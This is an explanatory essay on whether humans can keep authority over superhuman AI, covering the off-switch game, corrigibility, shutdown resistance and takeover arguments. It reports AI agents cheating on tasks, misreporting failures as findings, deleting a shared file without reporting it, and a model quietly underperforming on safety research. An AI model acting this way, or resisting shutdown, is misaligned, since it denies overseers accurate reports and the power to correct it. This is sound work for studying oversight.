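# Whether Humans Can Keep Governing Once AI Surpasses Them

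## The question and the two main answers

The question is whether humans could keep final authority in a society where artificial intelligence (AI) did nearly all intellectual work better than they did. In such a society, AI systems might judge a policy's effects more accurately than civil servants, run firms better than executives and write better laws than legislators. People could still vote and sign bills, but what would be left for them to decide? And could they enforce a decision if the AI systems, or the people who relied on them, had reason to work around it?

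Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly all cognitive work, does not exist yet, but people are already arguing publicly about who would govern if it did. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an opinion article for *Time*, Marshall (2026) wrote that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines, and that AI companies had disputed the matter openly that autumn.

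### Four parts of governing

The governing role is the power to set a society's goals and rules, to appoint and remove those who carry them out, and to reverse their decisions. It has four parts that usually go together: choosing goals, choosing means, holding office and being able to reverse a decision. For example, a parliament that wants less child poverty chooses a goal when it puts this ahead of lower taxes, and chooses means when it picks cash payments over free childcare. Its members hold office, meaning they have the seats and votes that make the choice official. They can reverse the decision if they can later repeal the law and actually stop the payments.

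A person can lose one of these and keep another. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, describe a proposal in which people list what an institution should achieve and leave its design to an AI system. The parliament could do the same with its poverty law, choosing the goal itself but letting an AI system choose between payments and childcare. The two choices can't be fully separated, though, because means have side effects, and whoever picks the means also picks which other goals suffer. If the AI system cut poverty by monitoring what families buy, it would decide a question about privacy that the parliament had never voted on.

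People can remain in office after losing their influence over decisions. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organisational decisions, applies this distinction to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs while managers keep the formal sign-off. This can happen without anyone seizing power, because users who watch a system outperform them may start to follow its judgement. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes how a hierarchy can form in practice this way without any formal grant of power.

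The ability to reverse a decision is probably the part of governing that is easiest to keep on paper and lose in practice. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) names two powers that people must retain, this one and the power to define an AI system's central aims. But according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers offer little protection unless they have the knowledge, skill and time to judge an action and the means to block or halt it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that without these, human review can become a formality, particularly where people tend to accept an output because a machine produced it. The reviewer may then take the blame for outcomes that no reviewer could have controlled. Explanations and confidence scores do not reliably fix the problem.

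Governing also depends on obedience. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished the formal right to issue a command from the probability that others will obey it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) takes this distinction as its starting point for AI in organisations. A parliament whose welfare offices, courts and police all ran on software it could not replace would still have the right to repeal its poverty law, but the payments might not stop.

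### What it means to be in control

Authors who warn about losing control to AI often don't define control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) propose defining it as the ability to choose goals that are achievable but not certain to happen anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. This definition excludes the sunrise, which would happen anyway, and winning a fair lottery, which nobody can do reliably.

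The definition separates an "entity", which sets goals, from the "system" that it uses to achieve them. An entity may be one person, a company or a research community with no one at its head, and an AI that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way also qualifies. To be in control an entity must meet four conditions, and AI can undermine each of them:

| Condition | What it requires | How AI can undermine it |
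|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Choosing attainable goals and changing them when circumstances change | Recommender systems radicalise social media users, who drop productive goals for unproductive ones |
| A working control loop | Sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, over and over | Long reliance on AI weakens people's own skill at making decisions |
| Requisite variety | Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts |
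| Goal alignment | Lower-level goals that serve the higher-level ones | An Air Canada chatbot gave customers discounts against company policy |

None of these examples involves a superintelligence. The case of the courts matters most here because the forged documents stop the judges from running the courts without giving any AI control of them.

Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A parliament might lose control of how a welfare office runs day to day and still reduce child poverty. A small group might also keep control while everyone else loses it. So a claim that humans will stay in charge needs to specify which humans and what they will be in charge of.

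This idea is broader than the one in most of the literature, where human control means people's ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems, whatever those systems' objectives are. People could have either kind of control with little or none of the other. Chin and colleagues allow that humanity might keep getting what it wants without directly controlling AI systems. A population that could switch its machines off, but could not feed itself without them, would have human control in the narrow sense and very little in the broad one.

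### Humans set the objectives, or the more capable party governs

One answer is that humans stay in charge because they set the AI systems' objectives. An objective is what a system is trying to bring about, whether people wrote it down or it formed in training. On this view, becoming more capable does not change a system's objectives, only how well it achieves them. A system might be better than any economist at reducing poverty, but it would try to do so only if someone had given it that aim. Greater skill would therefore make it more useful to people without leading it to compete with them for control.

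*The Authority Resolution Framework* applies a version of this argument to organisations. It argues that human staff persistently deviate from their superiors' orders, whereas an AI agent has no independent interest in consolidating authority and pursues whatever objective its designers configure. On this account, the agent is a perfect instrument for whoever controls its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. The online essay *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* makes the lack of independent will a design goal for superhuman systems, so that humans "ultimately supply the volition".

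Whether humans can keep governing depends on alignment, the match between an AI system's objectives and what the people it serves intend. If training produces an objective that nobody chose, people are not setting the system's goals, even if they think they are. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose 2019 book *Human Compatible* Chin and colleagues discuss, regards achieving alignment as the central challenge of advanced AI. One response is the off-switch game, a formal model of when a machine would let a person switch it off.

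The rival answer is that the more capable party ends up governing, whatever the initial arrangement. People who give this answer may mean that this would happen or that it should.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from historical analogies that when a much smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, it typically rebuilds that domain to suit its own ends, and the earlier inhabitants cannot undo the result. An agent that is better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination can take over resources and institutions. Formal checks then count for very little, because a legal right to make the final decision matters only to the extent that people can enforce it.

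A separate claim is that humans should hand control to AI. *The AGI Safety Playbook Is Broken*, a post on a personal blog, describes a camp that regards superintelligence as inevitable and believes that only a superintelligent AI could steer humanity towards a good future. Its members would therefore give control to such a system, provided that its builders had aligned it with human interests. This raises the issue of legitimacy, because evidence that an AI would write better laws does not establish that it has the right to rule.

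Someone who expects machines to take power and dreads it accepts the prediction but rejects the recommendation that people give up power. One can also believe that people could keep power indefinitely but should give it up anyway. Historical cases in which a weaker party kept control would be evidence against the prediction but not against the recommendation.

The distinction also separates the ways people could lose power. In a takeover, AI systems seize power against human will. In a handover, humans deliberately transfer final authority over society to AI. Some authors call this a "handoff", and critics call support for the idea "handoverism". Disempowerment is the wider term for humanity's loss of influence over its future, whether by takeover, handover or slow erosion.

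Even if AI systems succeeded in gaining power, humans would not by definition be disempowered. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, meaning money, technology and other things useful for many purposes, and asks whether this would disempower humans. Chin and colleagues list the three mechanisms that Bales considers: AI systems might actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation) or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Disenfranchisement is the closest of the three to losing the choice of goals, and it could happen while people are comfortable and well treated.

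People who give either answer tend to speak of "the AI" in the singular. The phrase reflects the single decision-maker assumption, which is that advanced AI will act as one agent with one set of objectives. Those who rely on objectives picture one machine receiving one set of instructions, so that getting the instructions right settles who governs. Those who expect the more capable party to govern add together the abilities of many systems and treat the total as a single rival that can plan and act as a unit. The engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for many separate AI services is the best-known attempt to do without the assumption.

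### How far AI had surpassed people by December 2026

AI outperforms the best humans at some kinds of work but still falls short of a competent employee at others. It has proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. On METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot with much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant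 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

METR's explanatory page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the tasks used to measure these time horizons as self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not what someone familiar with the project could do.

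Models do worse on tasks where no one can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

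The research group Epoch AI compared models with human employees more directly by giving the models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), by Hong, Burnham and Bye, describes such a shortfall in an earlier round. The leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text so low that 22% of runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding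 about the models under test, and a minister who received such a report could not easily have known that the limit had caused them.

No model passed any task, but Epoch had already removed one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The group now partly automates that step. A test that leaves out tasks machines have mastered will tend to understate how well they do the whole job.

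*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the result "almost" artificial general intelligence, which Mollick defines as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. For government, which tasks AI still does badly matters more than how many. Much of governing looks like the work that models do badly, because the goals conflict, no one can check the answer against a key, and the results may take years to appear. The case for letting present systems choose the means of policy is much stronger than the case for letting them choose its goals.

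People disagree about how long this will last. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws on a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the preceding twelve months. The investigators attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI's own contribution to research, though METR redacted their reasons from the public version. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

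Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks instead at how AI performs inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The two authors are partly measuring different things, since a model can improve very quickly on benchmarks and still be far less useful on messy work. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, people will have much longer than a year to decide who should govern.

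## Keeping control by setting the machine's objectives: the off-switch game

If greater skill only makes an AI system better at achieving its objective, whoever sets the objective governs. But a badly chosen objective is then dangerous, because the system would also use its skill against anyone who tried to change it. A machine needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from achieving almost any objective. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a parliament sets up a programme in which an AI system has the fixed objective of reducing measured child poverty. Repealing the programme would push the figure back up, so the system would have a reason to obstruct the repeal, and the parliament would lose the power to reverse its decision.

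Russell proposes that designers build the machine to satisfy human preferences rather than give it fixed goals. They should leave it uncertain what those preferences are and let it learn about them from what people do. An order to stop then counts as evidence that the machine has misjudged what people want. In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls the off-switch problem the core of the control problem. The off-switch game is the best-known attempt to show mathematically that his approach works.

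### Act, switch off or wait

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a single decision by a robot that works for a single human. The robot could take some action, such as booking a hotel. The human knows what the action is worth to her, a value called U. The robot wants U to be as high as possible but has only a probability for each value that U might take. It moves first and has three options:

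1. It can act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth U, whether good or bad.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches it off, for a value of 0.

A human who never errs allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot avoids the expected harm it would risk by acting at once and keeps the expected benefit it would lose by switching itself off. Its incentive to wait is the smaller of these two amounts, which is never negative and is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

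In Russell's example, a personal assistant named Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Neth (2025) calculates the value of each option in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from -40 to 60, so booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

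The robot defers because the human's decision carries information about U, not because she is stronger or has a right to decide. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0, which is never better than the larger of the two. So human control in this game depends on people being better judges of their own interests than the machine is.

### How human error changes the result

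The result depends on how often people make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and -20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 - 8 = -2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 6. Let e be the human's error rate, the probability that she stops a good action or allows a bad one. Stopping good actions lowers the value of waiting by 6e, and allowing bad ones lowers it by 8e, so waiting is worth 6 - 14e.

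If the machine learns more about what people want and becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 - 10.5e. The last row of the table extends this example.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Switching off | Waiting | Waiting is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | -2 | 0 | 6 - 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 - 10.5e | 0.095 |
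| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 - 10.1e | 0.020 |

In the first case, the machine would defer to the human even if she were wrong 40% of the time. In the third, it would go ahead without her if she were wrong just 3% of the time. The better the machine's information about what people want, the less reason it has to defer to them, even if their judgment is no worse.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate a robot's incentive to wait when its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive equals σ² times a measure of how closely the human's choices track U, minus the size of μ times the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As an example of a robot that should not wait, they describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the toddler does not know what the car is supposed to do,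 and the car already has that information.

Later work extended the analysis without removing this trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human sometimes errs and the machine has no uncertainty, waiting is never the best option.

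Making the machine very unsure of itself doesn't solve the problem. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but an underconfident one is of little use, because it keeps proposing actions it should have recognised as bad or asking about ones it should have taken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of value grows with the number of actions open to the robot. An AI system that drafted a national budget would have an enormous number of options, so insisting that it defer to humans could lose a lot of value.

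### When the uncertainty runs out

The game lasts for one decision, and the robot can learn about U only from the human's response. A real AI system could keep learning from other sources, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* bases an objection on this. The article sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

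In its example, an AI gives equal probability to three theories of what people want. When it begins to act on the first, its programmers head for the off switch. The AI concludes that the first theory is wrong but can't tell which of the other two is right, so if it carried on it could only compromise between them. The programmers know which is right, so shutting down and leaving matters to them may well produce a better result, even if they are much less skilled than the AI.

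But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory with its greater skill. From then on it would have no more reason to defer than a machine with a fixed goal. An AI that foresaw this would resist shutdown from the start.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) printed comments in which Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this. Russell replied that "keep observing" is also an action people might object to, for example because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. Unless observing is certain to be harmless, the AI does better to announce its plan and let people decide. Russell also objected that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given the true goal a probability of zero. He added that if the AI's final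 estimate were close enough to give people 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which may happen long before it is certain. He thought any rule for learning preferences that people now know how to write would leave the AI far from true human values at that point. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people could safely leave in charge, but the AI still would not let them switch it off.

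According to the post, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct, and neither side has settled that. But Yudkowsky's last point seems right even if Russell is right about the rest. It follows from the worked example that as the machine approaches certainty, almost any human error gives it a reason not to wait. The switch may therefore not work if the machine has learned people's preferences wrongly, which is when they would most need it. Uncertainty could still protect people for as long as the machine is learning, which might be a long time, since people keep forming preferences about new things.

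Astral Codex Ten uses "sovereign" for an AI so good that nobody would ever want to stop or redirect it. If designers succeeded in building one, the people living under it would get what they wanted, but they would no longer govern.

### When the machine knows things that people do not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, and the guarantee then fails even when the human is perfectly rational and shares all the robot's goals.

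In their example a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 (the computer crashes) |
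| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, which gives an average value of (-1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best possible assistant therefore acts without asking its user half the time. This works because legacy code never does much damage, and because the user can infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks.

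Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to the human without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. A superintelligence that had also worked out people's preferences would be close to the second case.

Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant of the example with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Allowing limited communication between them can also reduce deference. Unlimited communication restores the guarantee, because an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without losing any value. That is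 feasible for a file-deletion script, but it is hard to see how a legislature could take in everything that a superintelligence had observed about an economy.

One could also reply that nothing needs fixing, because the assistant bypasses the human only when this serves her better. Garber and colleagues respond that the values in such a model may leave out some of what people care about. These values leave out self-government, for example. If people care about making decisions themselves, as well as about the results, then acting without them harms them in a way the table doesn't include.

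### Doubts about the machine's reasoning

Neth questions whether an AI system would reason like the robot in the game. The proof relies on the idea that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because evidence can be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so real systems can at best approximate it. A system that recognised this about itself could rationally turn down free information, including a human's answer.

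Neth's other objection is that Alice's answer may not reflect what she wants, which is a problem even if Rob reasons perfectly. Suppose Rob is now 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, with its value equally likely to be anything from -10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. People misspeak, lie and deceive themselves, probably more often than that. Rob might also ask and then ignore the answer, which would be no better than not asking.

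A machine may be right to ignore an answer it has good grounds to doubt, as the car should ignore the toddler. But what Rob counts as good grounds depends on its prior beliefs about human preferences. Designers made the machine uncertain about those preferences because they could not write them down correctly. Now they would have to get the prior right instead, which Neth thinks is probably just as hard.

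Neth argues that even rare failures would matter because a single one could be irreversible, and borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. There is also little reason to expect failures to be rare.

The doubts about updating mainly undermine a mathematical guarantee of deference, since a system that only approximates correct reasoning might still defer nearly all the time. Misleading signals are a bigger problem for government. Voters exaggerate, ministers conceal their motives and lobbyists misstate what their clients would accept. An AI system that modelled these people accurately would often have reason to discount what they told it.

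According to Astral Codex Ten, MIRI also holds that nobody knows how to build this kind of uncertainty into a system trained by deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. Russell accepts this but thinks future systems might combine deep learning with methods that people can program directly.

### Training deference as an aim of its own

In Russell's scheme, the machine defers to people because of its uncertainty. Other researchers want to train deference in directly, as part of a property called corrigibility. A corrigible AI system lets the people responsible for it correct, modify or shut it down, doesn't deceive them, and keeps safety measures in working order. It would stop when told to, even if it was sure the order was a mistake.

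One advantage of building in corrigibility directly is that it requires less. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires an AI already trying to serve a human's preferences, which nobody knows how to ensure, and proposes a way to add corrigibility to any goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats corrigibility as an alternative to encoding the whole of human morality. It proves that its design is exactly corrigible in one round of the game with private information, and it limits the probability of a violation over longer periods with imperfect learning. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) would make corrigibility a model's only aim. The model would regard itself as a flawed tool and concentrate on helping the person it serves find and fix its flaws.

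Other results show how hard this is. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats only the attempts to prevent shutdown as a problem, since it might be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

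*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI which treats its goal as settled will count a human veto as a loss, whatever the goal is. The paper presents corrigibility as the best available reply. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make a system stably corrigible, meaning it would not drift back towards resisting correction.

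A corrigible superintelligence also looks paradoxical, because it would accept constraints that it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers three explanations. The system might value accepting constraints, but giving it that value is the alignment problem again. The constraints might hold no matter how capable it became, but nobody has demonstrated constraints like that. Or the system might be unable to overcome them, in which case it is not the superintelligence people worry about. The paper adds that a capable system might decide for itself to be corrigible, because keeping people's trust helps it govern well.

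The first of these routes is more promising than the paper suggests. Training a system to accept correction is still an alignment problem, but a much smaller one than teaching it everything people value, and people could then fix its other mistakes. The last route is less reassuring, since a machine that defers because it judges deference useful could later change its judgment.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, rejects the whole project, arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI and that partial safety is not enough where human survival is at stake. This is an argument against guaranteed control. No government fully controls its army or civil service, yet many have governed for centuries. But a government can usually replace a disobedient general with someone equally able, which may not be possible with an AI that surpasses humans.

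### Whether developers control objectives today

All of these proposals assume that developers can give an AI system the objective they want. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, but the objective forms during training, and the main evidence about it is the system's behavior. Checking whether a system cheats on ordinary tasks is a useful test of this assumption, because users want those tasks done properly.

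In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan publishes the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, December 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

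The spread suggests that developers have a good deal of influence over how often their models cheat. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But even the best model cheated sometimes. If a welfare agency used it for a million cases a day and the same rate held, it would cheat in 8,000 of them.

A low score also doesn't prove that a model has the right objective, since it might behave well only on the kinds of task testers think of. Asking the model is not a reliable check. When the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that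 in the institute's cybersecurity tests, five somewhat older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each run 475 times, cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a different kind of failure. One of its models had done worse work on safety research than on comparable tasks, without disclosing it. This is arguably more worrying than ordinary cheating, because people would rely on safety research to find and correct a wrong objective, and undisclosed poor work makes that harder. For now, developers can shape a model's objectives, but they can't set them exactly or confirm which objectives the model ended up with.

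### Which humans set the objectives

The off-switch game has one human and one robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, these could stand for the human race and all AI systems together. This treats each side as a single decision-maker, but humanity has no agreed set of preferences, and particular people would control any actual off switch.

Suppose an AI system serves the preferences of a whole population, and the head of government orders it to drop a corruption inquiry. The order is poor evidence of what everyone else wants. In the terms of the worked example, e is high, so the system should continue the inquiry. Many people would welcome that, but the same reasoning would let the system overrule any elected official whenever it was confident that it understood the public better.

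A corrigible system would stop instead, which gives great power to whoever has the authority to give it orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. It regards building a corrigible agent with adequate safeguards against misuse as an unsolved problem. Someone also has to decide which authority is legitimate. The system's developer, deploying organisation, operator and user may all want different things, and engineering alone cannot determine whose wishes come first.

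At present a small number of people make most of these choices. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose ways for everyone affected to take part at every stage of development. These people could help decide whether to build a system for a given use, which data to collect, how to label it, which type of model to train, what to reward, which values to instil, whether to release the result and how to adjust it afterwards. For instance, they could agree in advance on the most bias that a system for screening job applications may show and still be used. Taking the median of their proposed limits would reduce the influence of those who exaggerate.

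Bachmann and colleagues also offer a way to measure how much say people have. They treat an AI system as a voting rule that takes a request and the stated preferences of everyone affected, and produces an answer. One can then test it as theorists test voting rules, by checking whether stating a preference ever leaves a person worse off and whether the system avoids an answer when everybody prefers another possible one. A simple check is to run the system with and without the public's input. If everyone prefers the answer produced without it, something has gone wrong. Equal treatment is not enough, because a system that ignores everybody treats them all equally. Many current systems do ignore everybody, which Bachmann and colleagues compare to an extreme form of dictatorship.

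In this model, the company that builds the system sets the voting rule and does not vote. It could adopt all of these procedures and still be free to withdraw them. The public would then have a say in the goals but could not remove the people who decide whether its views count.

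## The argument that the less capable party cannot stay in charge

People who give a machine the wrong objective can still govern if they can correct it later. According to an argument older than the computer, they will not be able to, because a party that is worse at planning, persuading and inventing cannot keep authority for long over one that is better.

### From Turing to the gorilla problem

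The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes both men in a timeline of such ideas.

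In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described how people might lose control of a machine that was not trying to take it. He cited a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. People may be able to understand such a machine in principle, he argued, but only after it has acted. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, an owner who sets a bottle factory to maximum output can switch it off at any time, but unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

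Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. Something like this happened under the emperor Claudius, whose former slaves Narcissus and Pallas ran much of his government. But Narcissus died within weeks of Claudius, because his power depended on his master's favour.

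Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* the same year. In the passage reproduced on Today in Science History's page *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and says its apparent intentions are those of the programmer, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". This is an early version of the view that people govern by setting the objectives. But subsidiary intentions can cause a lot of trouble, as when a machine told to fetch the coffee resists shutdown so that it can do so. Samuel also assumes that the programmer specifies the intentions in advance, which today's developers can do only roughly.

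In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote Good usually leave out that condition.

Good later explained why cutting the power might not work. The machine could advise on the choice of its own operators, recommend high pay for them and pick older men who did not fear for their jobs. The public would still own the switch, but the machine would in effect have chosen who could use it. After that, it could replace the operators with robots.

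The best-known modern version is Russell's "gorilla problem". In Campanella's (2024) account, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and so caused their own marginalisation. Russell asks whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy", as a review by The Next Web puts it, in a world of much more intelligent machines. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same comparison with chimpanzees and blackbirds in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*. He writes that humanity can choose its future because of its unique mental abilities, and that it would give up that unique position by building something smarter.

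Ord doesn't treat the comparison with gorillas as proof. He writes that losing first place might not matter much on its own, because people could hope to keep control in many ways, though the few researchers working on them have found it harder than they expected. Gorillas had no such plans and never designed, trained or tested a human being, so their fate is much weaker evidence of what a large gap in ability does to a party that has tried to protect itself than to one that hasn't.

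### The premises one by one

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* breaks the reasoning into five steps, ending with the claim that a future outside human control would be bad by human values. A version that deals only with who governs needs these premises:

1. AI systems become much better than people at the work by which parties gain and keep power, such as planning, persuasion, invention and coordination.
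2. AI systems come to make most important decisions, because people delegate them or because the systems manoeuvre their way into making them.
3. Some of what the systems are trying to achieve conflicts with what people would decide.
4. People cannot reliably detect the conflict and correct the systems in time.
5. In such a conflict the more capable side wins, whatever the law provides.

If all five hold, people no longer govern. Superior ability alone is not enough to cause this. AI Impacts notes that people already own software that far surpasses them and makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes, and it has not disempowered them. For example, a chess engine can beat any grandmaster, but it has no goals involving its owner, and the owner can delete it.

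### The eight-year-old heir

Cotra made the best-known case that people could not detect the conflict in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes. It compares people to an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no adult he can trust. He must hire someone to run the company, invest his money and decide where he goes to school. He sees no CVs or references, and his wealth attracts all sorts of applicants. "Saints" want to look after his interests. "Sycophants" will do whatever pleases him now or satisfies the letter of his instructions. "Schemers" want the money and power for their own purposes.

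He can devise tests, but none of them works well:

- If he asks the applicants to explain their plans, he can pick only the plan that sounds best to a child.
- If he makes some decisions himself and hires whoever decides most like him, he gets a company run the way an eight-year-old would run it.
- If he gives each applicant a trial period, he will favour whoever makes him happiest or reports the most money, and a Schemer can behave well until the trial ends.

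By the time he grows up and sees his mistake, he may have neither the money nor the power to put it right.

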